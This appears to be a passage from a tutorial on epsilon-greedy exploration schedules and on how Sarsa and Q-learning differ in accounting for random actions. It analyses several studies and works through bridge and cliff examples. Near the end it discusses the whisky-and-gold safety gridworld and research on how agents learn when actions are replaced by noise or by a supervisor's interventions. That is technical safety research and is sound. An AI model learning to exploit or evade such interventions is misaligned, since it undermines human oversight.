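The clock t can count steps or episodes, and these give different schedules when episodes change length. An agent learning to balance a pole may go from 20 steps per episode to 200, and a step clock then lowers epsilon ten times as fast per episode as it did at the start. Suzuki and Watabe (2026), in *Investigation of Automated Design of Quantum Circuits for Imaginary Time Evolution Methods*, had a related problem with an agent that builds quantum circuits one gate at a time. Exponential decay on the total step count cut exploration too early, and the agent tried few new circuits later in training. They replaced the total with the number of finished episodes plus the number of steps already taken in the current one. With a factor of 0.99 and 20 steps per episode, this makes epsilon 0.37 at the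 start of the hundredth episode, compared with about two billionths under the total step count. Epsilon also falls within each episode and recovers at the start of the next, so the agent explores the first gates of a circuit more than the last.

Practitioners often have epsilon decay over a share of the training run, anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of it. The floor is the exploration rate that remains after the decay ends.

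### Counting the random draws

The expected number of random draws is the sum of epsilon over all steps. A linear fall from 1.0 to 0.1 over a million steps averages 0.55 and gives about 550,000 draws. Exponential decay at 0.9999 per step gives only about 10,000, however long the run lasts. Epsilon reaches 0.1 after 23,000 steps and 0.01 after 46,000, so in a million-step run the agent is almost purely greedy for more than 95% of the time. If a program applies the same factor once per episode and each episode has 200 steps, the total approaches 2 million over a long enough run. The effect of a decay factor copied from another project therefore depends on whether it is applied per step or per episode.

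With four actions, three quarters of the draws are non-greedy, which makes about 412,500 under the linear schedule and 7,500 under the exponential one.

For a small task, 10,000 draws are plenty. On Jueng's 25-cell grid, the agent would try each action in each cell 100 times at random if it visited all cells equally often. But the total is a poor guide when the agent must take several non-greedy actions to reach a reward.

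### Rewards several random actions away

Suppose the agent can reach a reward only by taking k particular actions in a row, none of which is currently greedy. Each has probability ε/|A|, so an attempt succeeds with probability

(ε/|A|)ᵏ.

With four actions, the chance that random exploration picks a particular sequence of five moves is about 1 in 1,000 at an epsilon of 1, 1 in 33,000 at 0.5, 1 in 100 million at 0.1, and 1 in 10 trillion at a floor of 0.01. A small floor lets the agent keep correcting single mistakes, but the agent will almost never find anything that takes five exploratory moves in a row to reach.

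The next table applies this to whole schedules. Each run lasts a million steps, the agent gets one attempt every 100 steps, and the reward is five non-greedy moves away.

| Schedule | Random draws | Chance of finding the reward at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for 550,000 steps, then 0 | 550,000 | 99.5% |
| Linear, 1.0 to 0.1 over the whole run | 550,000 | 84% |
| Constant 0.55 | 550,000 | 39% |
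| Exponential, 1.0 to 0.1 over the whole run | 391,000 | 57% |
| Linear, 1.0 to 0.1 over 100,000 steps, then constant | 145,000 | 17% |
| Exponential, 0.9999 per step, floor of 0.01 | 19,400 | 2% |

The first three schedules make the same number of random draws, yet their chances range from 39% to 99.5%. A high epsilon makes consecutive random actions more likely, and five in a row help far more here than five spread over an episode. For the same reason, the linear schedule makes nine tenths of its expected discoveries in the first 35% of the run, while epsilon is still above 0.68. Later random draws help the agent compare actions close to its greedy path.

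This calculation favours keeping epsilon at 1 for as long as possible, but it assumes that the agent can always reach the place where the five moves begin. If that place is at the far end of the ten-cell bridge, an agent that acts entirely at random gets there only once in 1,024 episodes, and its chance of then completing the five moves as well is about one in a million overall. If the agent has already learned to go forward, a lower epsilon gets it across more often but makes the five moves less likely. The chance of doing both is highest when epsilon is 2/3, at about 1 in 138,000. At 0.1, it is 1 in 134 million. The best value depends on how much of the route the agent has already learned. A gradual decay has the advantage of passing through the useful range even if nobody knows where it lies.

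### How the layout of rewards changes the calculation

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, turn this reasoning into a general theory. They study what they call myopic exploration, which adds random variation to the current best policy without tracking how uncertain the agent is about each action. Their central quantity, the myopic exploration gap, measures how easily such an agent can discover that its greedy policy is not the best one. For a task with a finite table, it is the largest value of

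(return of a better policy − return of the greedy policy)/√c

over all better policies. The number c is the smallest factor, at least 1, such that neither the better policy nor the greedy one visits any state-action pair more than c times as often as the epsilon-greedy policy does. A better policy scores highly if it improves the return a lot and passes through places where the agent already collects data.

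The number of episodes in which the agent still follows an inferior greedy policy is at most proportional to 1/gap², ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the task. Dann and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so a better analysis could not remove this dependence. If the better policy differs from the greedy one by k actions, c is roughly (|A|/ε)ᵏ, ignoring the chance that the other steps go as planned. The number of episodes then also grows as (|A|/ε)ᵏ, the inverse of the chance of success calculated above.

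Changing the rewards is often the best way to make k smaller. Dann and colleagues compare three versions of a grid task in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal. In the first version, the only reward is at the goal. The second adds small rewards, which they call breadcrumbs, every few steps along the shortest path, so the agent never needs more than a few new actions to improve its return. With four actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and a breadcrumb every second step, the factor 1/gap² falls from about 3 × 10²¹ to about a million. In the third version, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal. The agent quickly learns to collect them all, and from there the goal is as hard to find as if there were no breadcrumbs. Its score rises and levels off as it would if it had solved the task, and a schedule that lowers epsilon at that point leaves the agent permanently following the wrong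 path.

Potential-based shaping assigns each state a potential and adds the difference in potential between successive states to the reward. This leaves every policy's total return unchanged, and Dann and colleagues show that it also leaves the exploration gap unchanged. They attribute its success in practice to the Q-table's starting values, which can be optimistic or pessimistic relative to the new rewards.

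They also derive how epsilon should depend on the length of the run. The total regret over T episodes of H steps has two parts: the shortfall of the greedy policies, and the cost of the random actions, which is at most εHT. A higher epsilon reduces the first part and increases the second. In the grid with a breadcrumb every B steps, the best epsilon is proportional to

T^(−1/(B + 1)).

If a run becomes 100 times as long, the best epsilon falls by a factor of ten when B is 1, but only by a factor of about two when B is 5. A longer run therefore justifies a smaller cut in epsilon when discoveries are harder. Dann and colleagues keep epsilon fixed within each run and leave decay to future work, so this is a rule for the general level of epsilon. The rule also assumes that reward earned in training counts. If only the final greedy policy matters, the εHT term drops out and the case for a higher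 epsilon is stronger.

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023), which analyzes the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that replaces the Q-table with a neural network, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its bound on the error is multiplied by γ + c(1 − γ) in each iteration, where this c is smaller when the schedule's epsilon values are lower. With γ at 0.99, the bound takes about 77 iterations to halve if c is 0.1 and about 138 if c is 0.5. The paper presents this as support for the usual practice of exploring more at first and less once the agent has gained enough knowledge. Neither theory specifies when to switch, which depends on the task.

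### Sweeps that scored the training policy

Several recent studies compare schedules directly, but some score the training policy, so slow decay scores lower because the agent is still taking more random actions. Suppose two agents have both learned the bridge perfectly halfway through a million-step run. The agent on the linear schedule still has an epsilon of 0.55 and completes 12% of its crossings, while the agent on the 0.9999 schedule completes practically all of them, even though their Q-tables are equally good.

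This problem affects the sweep in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (Perkins, Escobar and Green, 2025). They trained a DQN on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each step, up to 500. With exponential decay, a factor of 0.9999 per step gave the highest training reward. Smaller factors left the agent stuck with a poor policy, so the lower reward reflected a failure to learn. Larger factors lowered the reward because the agent acted at random too often, which may have reduced the training score without making the learned policy worse.

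Perkins and colleagues also tried other shapes and concluded that rapid decay tends to work better, because inverse and sinusoidal schedules earned more reward than linear and logarithmic ones. The numbers of random draws do not support this. The linear schedule, which reaches zero after 25,000 steps, makes 12,500 random draws, and the sinusoidal one makes about 6,400. But if the logarithmic schedule uses the natural logarithm, it decays faster than the sinusoidal one, making only about 2,200 random draws and bringing epsilon down to 0.54 within the first 100 steps, and it still earned less. The ranking of shapes is also weak evidence because results differed substantially from run to run, and Perkins and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor a separate test of the greedy policy.

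Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026) ran a more careful sweep in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, also measuring training reward. Their agent sets the transmission power of each user of a base station to one of four levels, which gives 64 joint actions for three users and 1,024 for five. Epsilon fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of the run. With three users, the average reward over the last 30 episodes was between 195.1 and 196.2 for all four schedules, with a standard deviation of about 19 between runs (p = 0.96). With five users, the averages ranged from 278 to 304, with the highest from the slowest decay, and the paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.002).

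The first result doesn't show that the speed of decay is unimportant on the smaller task, because the four schedules are nearly the same. If each run has 50,000 steps, as in the study's main experiments, the slowest schedule produces about 26,000 random draws and the fastest about 23,900, a difference of 9%. A sweep this narrow was unlikely to find an effect.

The significant result for five users is also doubtful. The averages differ by at most 26, while the standard deviations are between 54 and 62, so the scores of the four schedules overlap heavily. A test statistic of 14.7 would require almost no overlap with the five runs per schedule reported in the results table, since the maximum would be 17.9. The ten runs mentioned in the text would not resolve the conflict either. The test probably used single episodes as independent observations, although all episodes in a run come from the same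 network. The ranking of the schedules also does not follow their decay speed, since the fastest decay came second.

There is still good reason to expect exploration to matter more with five users. In this task the next state does not depend on the action, so the agent never needs a sequence of random moves (k is 1), but it does need to try each action often enough. About 26,000 random draws, spread over all the channel conditions, give each of the 64 actions with three users around 400 tries, but each of the 1,024 actions with five users only 25. Other choices had larger effects than the schedule. With three users, a network that predicts only the immediate reward reached 4.01 bits per channel use, against 2.72 for the DQN.

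### Sweeps that scored the greedy policy

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained an agent to swing up a hanging pole on a physical cart and then balance it. NFQ2.0 is a form of Q-learning that refits a neural network to all its stored experience between episodes. Epsilon fell linearly from 0.8 to 0.05 over the first 125 of 500 episodes, and they tested the greedy policy after every episode. In five runs, the agent found its best policy after 93 episodes on average, when epsilon was still about 0.24.

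A training score would not have shown this, because even at an epsilon of 0.05, about one random action per second on this machine, the pole fell regularly under policies that kept it up for minutes when run greedily. Lange and colleagues conclude that on their system only a separate greedy test can distinguish a stable policy from an unstable one.

They also tried constant values of epsilon, apparently with one run each. The best policy came after 93 episodes with an epsilon of 0.1 and after 189 with an epsilon of 0, but they saw no significant difference in learning speed. The purely greedy agent balanced the pole most steadily, probably because the cost function rewarded every gain in the pole's height, which guided the agent toward balancing it.

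When they removed this guidance and rewarded only the upright position, exploration became the bottleneck. With the standard schedule, four of five runs first reached the goal after roughly 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, and the fifth did not reach it in 300. Adding one recorded episode of a successful swing-up to the initial data restored the earlier speed in both runs where they tried it. Here, a better reward or a single demonstration helped more than changing the schedule probably would.

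Bailey and Guy (2025) tested a wider range of speeds in *Optimizing Metachronal Paddling with Reinforcement Learning at Low Reynolds Number*. Their agent uses tabular Q-learning to coordinate three pairs of paddles on a simulated swimmer in a very viscous fluid. They compared decay factors of 0.99 and 0.75 per episode with fixed epsilons of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, in ten runs each of 300 episodes with 300,000 steps. The swimmer was fastest with the 0.99 factor, the slower decay, and second fastest with 0.75. With a fixed epsilon, it was slower than with either decay and did not improve over the episodes.

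The total number of random draws does not explain this order, because a fixed epsilon of 0.1 makes 9 million, between the 0.75 schedule's 1.2 million and the 0.99 schedule's roughly 28.5 million, yet it did worse than both. Bailey and Guy describe the scores as the speeds of the resulting strokes, and they demonstrate a learned stroke with learning switched off, so the scores appear to come from the greedy policy. One detail, that a swimmer always acting at random would never improve, fits a training score better, because Q-learning in a deterministic task like this one should be able to learn a good greedy policy even from random actions. The comparison between the two decaying schedules is safer, because both had a low epsilon by the end (0.05 and practically zero), so random actions can hardly have favoured the slower one.

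Gimelfarb and colleagues ran the largest and oldest of these comparisons. They tested constant, exponential and power schedules on a grid, a cart and pole, and a supply chain, each with a Q-table and with a DQN. They ran every setting 100 times and tested the greedy policy after each episode. No type of schedule did well in every case. Exponential decay worked on the grid but did poorly on the supply chain with a Q-table. Power decay did well on the supply chain with a Q-table but fell behind other schedules when a DQN replaced the table. Because the best shape changed with the learning method on the same task, a schedule tuned on a small tabular version of a problem may not suit the full problem.

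### Letting the data set epsilon

Gimelfarb and colleagues ran this comparison to test an adaptive method, ε-BMC, which sets epsilon from the agent's own estimates. It starts from expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa that updates towards the average value of the next actions under the training policy. For an epsilon-greedy policy, that target is a mixture:

(1 − ε) × (r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b)) + ε × (r + γ × mean_b Q(s′, b)).

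The first bracket is the Q-learning target, which relies entirely on the current Q-values. The second weights every action equally, as if the Q-values held no information. Epsilon can therefore represent the degree of belief in the second model. After each step, ε-BMC uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the two models predict the observed return and adjusts epsilon to favour the better one. The agent can still use the ordinary Q-learning update for its table.

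The "observed return" in this comparison is the mixed target, which depends on the agent's Q-values. If epsilon is below one half, the mixture always lies closer to the greedy target than to the uniform one, so the evidence never favours the uniform model. Gimelfarb and colleagues use this to prove that epsilon never rises if it starts at 0.5 or lower. If all actions in the next state have the same Q-value, the two targets are equal and epsilon does not change.

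This makes the method attractive when rewards are rare. If the Q-table starts at zero, epsilon keeps its initial value until the agent finds the first reward, whereas a time-based schedule would keep lowering it. But epsilon falls whenever Q-values differ, whether they are right or wrong. On a grid with misleading small rewards, it would fall as the agent learned to collect them. Epsilon also cannot rise again if the task changes.

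In the experiments, ε-BMC matched or beat the fixed schedules and VDBE, an older adaptive method that adjusts epsilon according to the size of the errors in the Q-value updates, except in two cases where a rival converged slightly earlier. One setting still needs tuning, the strength of the initial belief in epsilon, which determines how quickly epsilon can fall. With a Q-table, the value was 1 for the grid, 10 for the cart and pole, and 1,000 for the supply chain. Choosing one number is easier than choosing both a shape and its parameters, but the speed of decay is still partly a human decision. None of the 2025 and 2026 sweeps described above included an adaptive method.

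### A procedure for choosing a schedule

1. Decide whether reward earned during training counts. If only the final greedy policy matters, random actions in training cost nothing except time.
2. Estimate k, the longest sequence of non-greedy actions the agent may need before its return improves. About 3 × |A|ᵏ attempts at an epsilon of 1 give a 95% chance of at least one success. With four actions, that is 3,072 attempts for k = 5 and more than 3 million for k = 10.
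3. If that number is out of reach, change the rewards or add a demonstration before adjusting the schedule.
4. Start with a linear fall from 1.0 over a quarter to a half of the run, and a floor between 0.01 and 0.05. Lange and colleagues chose a schedule of this kind because it worked reliably even when other settings were poor. If the agent can always reach the start of the difficult sequence, hold epsilon at 1.0 for the attempts in step 2 before the fall begins.
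5. Use a step clock if episodes have a fixed length. If their length changes a lot during training, use an episode clock, and recompute the budget.
6. Compare at least three speeds whose random draws differ by a factor of three or more. Run each with several seeds, and score the greedy policy.
7. Choose the fastest decay whose greedy scores, including those of its worst runs, are no lower than those of slower schedules.

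When several learning agents interact, as in pricing experiments, the speed of decay can also affect which behaviour they settle into, so a good score for one agent is not enough to judge the schedule.

Decay that is too fast tends to make results differ between seeds. Some runs find the goal and improve quickly, while others perform like an agent that has never seen it, as the fifth run on the physical cart and pole did. The greedy score stops improving soon after epsilon becomes small, and longer runs do not help. One way to check is to take the final Q-table of a poor run, raise epsilon to 0.5 for a while, let it fall again, and test the greedy policy. If the score improves, the first schedule ended exploration too early. If it doesn't, the agent may need a longer sequence of moves than the second round of exploration allowed, or the problem may have another cause. For example, Bailey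 and Guy found that when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97, a simpler swimmer with two pairs of paddles never learned an effective stroke in any of their tests, however long it trained.

When decay is too slow, the greedy score reaches its final level long before epsilon reaches its floor. The training score keeps rising after that only because the agent takes fewer random actions, and the data it collects no longer improves the greedy score. Slow decay does more harm in tasks where a random action can end the episode, because the greedy score stays low until epsilon has fallen far enough for the agent to reach the later states. At an epsilon of 0.5, even an agent whose greedy action is always to go forward crosses the ten-cell bridge in only 16% of episodes.

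## Whether the learned values allow for random actions

A decay schedule sets how often the agent acts at random, and the update rule determines whether the Q-values include the reward lost to those random actions. Sarsa includes this loss and Q-learning doesn't, so two agents that follow the same schedule on the same task can learn different greedy policies. Which agent does better after training depends on how often it still acts at random once deployed.

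### The one term that differs

After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, both methods move the entry for the action just taken towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, random or not. Sarsa cannot update until the agent has chosen a′. Its name lists the five items the update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Rummery and Niranjan introduced the method in 1994, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Sarsa's target equals Q-learning's when a′ is the greedy action and is lower when a′ is a random action with a lower Q-value.

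Suppose that each step on the ten-cell bridge now gives a reward of −1 and a fall adds a further −100. No discount is necessary, because the penalty per step already makes bumping into the wall worse than stepping forward. The agent moves from the ninth cell to the tenth, where its table holds −1 for going forward, −2 for each bump and −101 for the drop. Q-learning's target is −1 − 1 = −2, whatever the agent does next. With epsilon at 0.1, Sarsa's target is −2 with probability 92.5%, −3 with probability 5% and −102 with probability 2.5%, which averages −4.55. The difference of 2.55 is the expected loss from a possible random draw in the tenth cell. Every other cell adds a similar loss, and the updates carry the total back to the start of the bridge.

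Sarsa's target is right on average, but single updates are noisy. If the entry for going forward from the ninth cell is −2 and the learning rate is 0.3, one fall from the tenth cell moves that entry to −32. The entry for bumping into the wall in the ninth cell is about −3, so bumping becomes the greedy action there until later updates correct the error.

Expected Sarsa removes this source of noise by averaging over the next action. Its target, which ε-BMC also uses, gives the highest entry weight 1 − ε and the mean of all entries weight ε. The four entries in the tenth cell have a mean of −26.5, so the target is −1 − 0.9 − 2.65 = −4.55 at every update, and the entry in the ninth cell moves from −2 to about −2.8. Averaging over all the actions takes slightly more computation per step.

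### A bridge and a detour

The agent now has a choice of route. It starts at a fork with four actions. One leads onto the bridge, one leads onto a detour of 16 cells, and two run into a wall. On the detour, every action except going forward leaves the agent where it is, so a random action can delay the agent but cannot harm it. The figures below leave out the step at the fork, which affects both routes equally.

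Q-learning compares a 10-step route over the bridge with a 16-step alternative. Epsilon does not affect this comparison, because each target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next state onwards. As long as the agent keeps trying both routes, it learns to prefer the bridge at every value of epsilon.

Sarsa compares the costs that an epsilon-greedy agent actually pays. On the detour, the agent moves forward with probability 1 − 0.75ε at each step, so 16 cells take

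16/(1 − 0.75ε)

steps on average. On the bridge, let f be the chance of falling at some point, which is one minus the completion rate:

f = 1 − ( (1 − 0.75ε)/(1 − 0.5ε) )¹⁰.

The agent falls with probability 0.25ε at each step, so f is 0.25ε times the average number of steps, and that number is 4f/ε. The total cost of the bridge is therefore

4f/ε + 100f.

At an epsilon of 0.01, f is 0.0248, the walk takes 9.94 steps on average, and the total is 9.94 + 2.48 = 12.4. The table gives the same calculation for other values of epsilon.

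| Epsilon | Bridge: steps | Bridge: expected cost of falls | Bridge: total | Detour: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| 0.0264 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 17.3 |

The two routes have the same expected total penalty at an epsilon of about 0.026. This can be roughly checked by hand. Ten steps with a fall probability of 0.25ε each add about 250ε to the bridge's expected penalty, and the bridge saves six steps, so the routes break even near 6/250 = 0.024. The break-even epsilon is almost inversely proportional to the penalty for a fall, so a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to about 0.0024.

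An agent trained with Q-learning incurs a penalty of 32.8 per episode if it keeps an epsilon of 0.1, and 10 once the random actions stop. For an agent trained with Sarsa at the same epsilon, the penalties are 17.3 and 16. The Q-learning agent is the better one to deploy greedily, even though its deployment gap is 22.8 and the Sarsa agent's is only 1.3. A small gap may simply mean that the agent has learned a longer route that avoids places where random actions lead to large penalties.

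Decay schedules usually end at a floor between 0.01 and 0.05, which can be above or below this break-even point. The choice of floor therefore determines which route Sarsa learns, while for Q-learning it affects the training score but not the route.

### Cliff walking and other small tasks

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example involves the same choice on a larger grid. With epsilon fixed at 0.1, Q-learning takes the path along the edge and its training return settles at roughly −50 per episode, while Sarsa takes a path through the upper part of the grid and its return settles at roughly −25.

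The book also reproduces a 2009 experiment in which van Seijen and colleagues ran the cliff task with the same epsilon at a range of learning rates. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes, in 50,000 runs, and over 100,000 episodes, in 10 runs. Expected Sarsa outperformed the other two methods at every learning rate. In the long runs, ordinary Sarsa came close to it only at a learning rate of 0.1. At high learning rates, Sarsa's values diverged, and its average return over 100,000 episodes was lower than over the first 100. Anyone choosing Sarsa for its caution therefore has good reason to use Expected Sarsa on tasks like this, where all the randomness comes from the policy.

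In their short runs, Q-learning did best with a learning rate somewhat below 1. They had not expected this, since its updates contain no randomness on a deterministic task. They explain that Q-learning first finds paths some way from the cliff, then moves closer to the edge as its values improve. A somewhat slower learner takes longer to reach the edge and falls less often in the meantime. Improving the greedy policy can therefore lower the training score.

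*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) repeats the contrast with an epsilon of 0.3. Its Q-learning agent walks directly above the cliff, while its Sarsa agent keeps its distance. Among Q-learning agents with an epsilon of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, those with a higher epsilon performed worse because they fell more often.

Sarsa can learn the shortest route even though its values allow for random actions. In another of Sutton and Barto's tasks, wind pushes the agent upward in some columns of a grid. Each step gives a reward of -1, and no action brings a large penalty. With epsilon fixed at 0.1, Sarsa learned a greedy policy that takes the minimum of 15 steps, although random actions raised the average in training to about 17. The random actions made every route somewhat slower but did not change which one was best, so allowing for them changed the learned values but left the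 greedy policy optimal.

Random actions can change which action is best if they harm some choices more than others. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic task that has three states, two actions (l and r) and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, r is the better action in one of the states, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. But r exposes the agent to another state in which a wrong action is harmful. If half of all actions are exploratory, l becomes the better action, with a value of 58.8 against 58.6 for r. They credit the general observation to Sutton and Barto and to John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994).

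In this example, exploration lowers the value of r by 17.2, and switching to l recovers only 0.2 of that. On the bridge with an epsilon of 0.1, random actions lower the return by 22.8, and taking the detour recovers 15.5 of that. Changing the update rule helps most when the agent has a safe alternative that is only slightly worse. Without one, the only effective remedy is to take fewer random actions.

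### What Sarsa converges to

If epsilon decays to zero under the GLIE conditions, Sarsa's Q-values converge to those of the optimal policy, just as Q-learning's do. To prove this, Singh and colleagues write Sarsa's target as Q-learning's target plus a correction:

γ × ( Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ).

The correction is zero when the next action is greedy and zero or negative otherwise. For an epsilon-greedy policy, its average is −γε times the difference between the highest and mean table entries for s′, which gives the 2.55 in the earlier example. This average goes to zero as epsilon does, provided the table entries stay bounded.

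To show that the entries stay bounded, they compare Sarsa with two other processes that update the same state-action pairs in the same order. One is ordinary Q-learning, and the other replaces the maximum in the target with a minimum. Both converge, and Sarsa's entries always lie between theirs.

If epsilon stays fixed, Sarsa converges to a different set of values. They satisfy

Q̄(s, a) = average of r + γ × ( (1 − ε) × max_b Q̄(s′, b) + ε × mean_b Q̄(s′, b) ),

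where the average covers the random rewards and next states that follow action a in state s. The equation has exactly one solution. Take any two tables whose entries differ by at most d. In every state, their highest entries and their mean entries also differ by at most d, so the right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Repeatedly replacing a table with its right-hand side therefore shrinks all differences to zero, and every starting table leads to the same solution. This argument needs a discount factor below 1. On the bridge, a factor close enough to 1 leaves the order of the routes unchanged at each epsilon in the table except the break-even point.

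Singh and colleagues also prove that the greedy action under these values is the best one for an agent that must keep exploring. Sarsa with a fixed epsilon converges to the best policy among those that have one preferred action in each state and replace it with a uniform random draw with probability epsilon. The epsilon-greedy policy built on the optimal Q-values is also in this class, but it is not always the best member, as when it takes the bridge with epsilon at 0.1.

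Their proof constructs a second MDP in which the random draws are part of the environment. On the bridge with an epsilon of 0.1, choosing to go forward in this MDP moves the agent forward with probability 92.5%, leaves it in place with probability 5% and drops it with probability 2.5%. An ordinary optimal policy for this second MDP is the best exploring policy for the first. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, developed this idea into two general approaches to learning policies that are optimal given a fixed exploration mechanism. They made simple changes to existing tabular and deep methods and got better results than with the originals.

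Sarsa can be slow to adjust its policy as epsilon falls, a practical weakness that the limit theorems do not show. Suppose the agent has learned to take the detour under an epsilon of 0.1, and epsilon then drops to 0.01. The bridge is now the better route, but the agent enters it only through a random draw at the fork, about once in 400 episodes. Its estimated cost for the bridge must fall from 32.8 to below 16.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about 17 visits, or some 6,800 episodes, even if the estimates for later steps on the bridge adjust at once. Q-learning has no such delay, because its targets do not depend on epsilon. When epsilon has just reached its floor, a Sarsa agent may therefore still be following a policy suited to an earlier value.

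### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which the agent, unlike on the bridge, can influence how often it acts at random. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a gold coin, which gives a reward of 50. It loses 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but this raises epsilon to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. With four actions available, the agent then takes its greedy action 32.5% of the time. It observes whether it has drunk the whisky, so it can learn separate values for states before and after drinking.

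Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent that combines several improvements to DQN, was trained in two versions, one with the Q-learning update and one with the Sarsa update. Each version trained for a million steps, with epsilon at 0.2 until the agent drank the whisky. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky and earned lower returns, while the Sarsa version learned to walk around the flask.

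A Q-learning agent drinks because the target for that move is the reward of 5, minus 1 for the step, plus the discounted value of the best action in the drunk state, which is to walk towards the gold. The target for that action is also calculated as if the best action will follow, and so on until the agent reaches the gold. The drunk agent mostly moves at random, but each random move updates only the value of the action taken, so the value of walking straight ahead stays high. The learned values of the drunk states are therefore those of a steady walk to the gold. Sarsa's targets include the random moves, which lowers the values of the drunk states and therefore the value of drinking.

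The result depends on turning off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, which add up the rewards of several actual steps before using the learned value estimates. Leike and colleagues turned them off because with three-step returns the Q-learning version also quickly learns to avoid the whisky. Those three steps include random actions, so the target reflects some of the reward lost to them. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs, which makes the results look more stable than they were, but theory predicts the contrast and a later experiment reproduced it.

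In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran that experiment on a smaller grid with Q-tables. After the agent drank, a random action, biased away from the gold, replaced its chosen one 90% of the time. The Q-learning agent still learned to drink. A Sarsa agent that used the executed actions learned to avoid the flask, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for policies with a high total reward without using Q-values.

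Language-model agents show a similar difference between learning from actual returns and planning without them. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a text version of the task that did not mention the loss of control. With fixed prompts, both models kept taking the direct path through the flask and earned a return of about 1. When they could reflect on the rewards of earlier episodes and revise their instructions, they learned to take the six-step path around the flask and earned 44. They could learn this from the visible reward because the random actions lowered it.

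### Why Q-learning ignores changes to its actions

Langlois and Everitt prove a general version of the whisky result. They extend the MDP with a rule that may replace the policy's chosen action before it reaches the environment. The rule can represent exploration noise, a faulty motor or a supervisor's intervention. They show that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values of the task *without* the replacements, provided the agent still executes every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates meet the usual conditions.

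The proof is short. The equation that Q-learning solves is

Q(s, a) = average of r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b).

The Bellman optimality equation, which defines the values Q-learning estimates, contains the rewards, the transitions and a maximum over actions, but no term for how the agent selects its actions. Random actions therefore affect which entries the agent updates and how often, but not the values those entries converge to. Convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so a rule that always blocks some action prevents the agent from learning that action's value, even if the policy is epsilon-greedy.

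Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their two agents to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction is not enough to explain the difference, because Sarsa has two natural versions when something replaces the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed next action in its target, while virtual Sarsa draws a next action from the agent's unmodified policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning if its policy becomes greedy in the limit, and it drank the whisky in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

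An off-policy method can also be cautious. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested one such method, G-learning, on the cliff with an epsilon of 0.1. Its target is based on a softer policy than the greedy one, and early in learning that policy favors paths far from the edge. G-learning avoided the cliff better than expected Sarsa did.

Whether the learned values allow for random actions depends on which next action the update target assumes. Another theorem by Langlois and Everitt covers any rule for choosing that action. If the rule converges over time and some table of values is consistent with it, the learned values converge to that table. For empirical Sarsa, such a table may not exist. In their counterexample, the environment replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. The action has the highest value while the policy is uncertain,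 but not once the policy always chooses it, so no greedy policy is consistent with its own values. Drawing random actions uniformly with a fixed epsilon does not cause this problem.

The action that a program records can matter as much as the update rule. If the whisky task's log stored the action the agent intended, Q-learning would treat the stumbles as part of the environment and learn to avoid the flask. The second MDP in the proof about fixed epsilon uses the same method. Similarly, if a robot's motors sometimes slip, Q-learning can account for the slips when the log records the intended command instead of the executed movement. The program must still vary the intended actions, because a log of only greedy intentions contains no evidence about the alternatives. Ignoring replaced actions can also be useful, for example when a supervisor's interruptions should not change what an agent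 learns.

### Matching the update to the deployed policy

If the deployed policy will be greedy, Q-learning is the natural choice, because it learns values for an agent that never acts at random. Sarsa can reach the same policy, but only if epsilon falls far enough and the agent then trains long enough for its values to adjust. On the bridge, a greedy agent using values learned by Sarsa with an epsilon floor of 0.05 would take six more steps than necessary in every episode.

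If the deployed agent will keep a known epsilon, its values should include the cost of those random actions. Expected Sarsa can do this without tying the training schedule to the deployment setting. Write ε_d for the epsilon planned for deployment and use the target

r + γ × ( (1 − ε_d) × max_b Q(s′, b) + ε_d × mean_b Q(s′, b) ).

The agent can collect its experience with an epsilon higher than ε_d. This makes the method off-policy, and the general theorem of Langlois and Everitt covers it for a Q-table, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Setting ε_d to zero gives Q-learning exactly.

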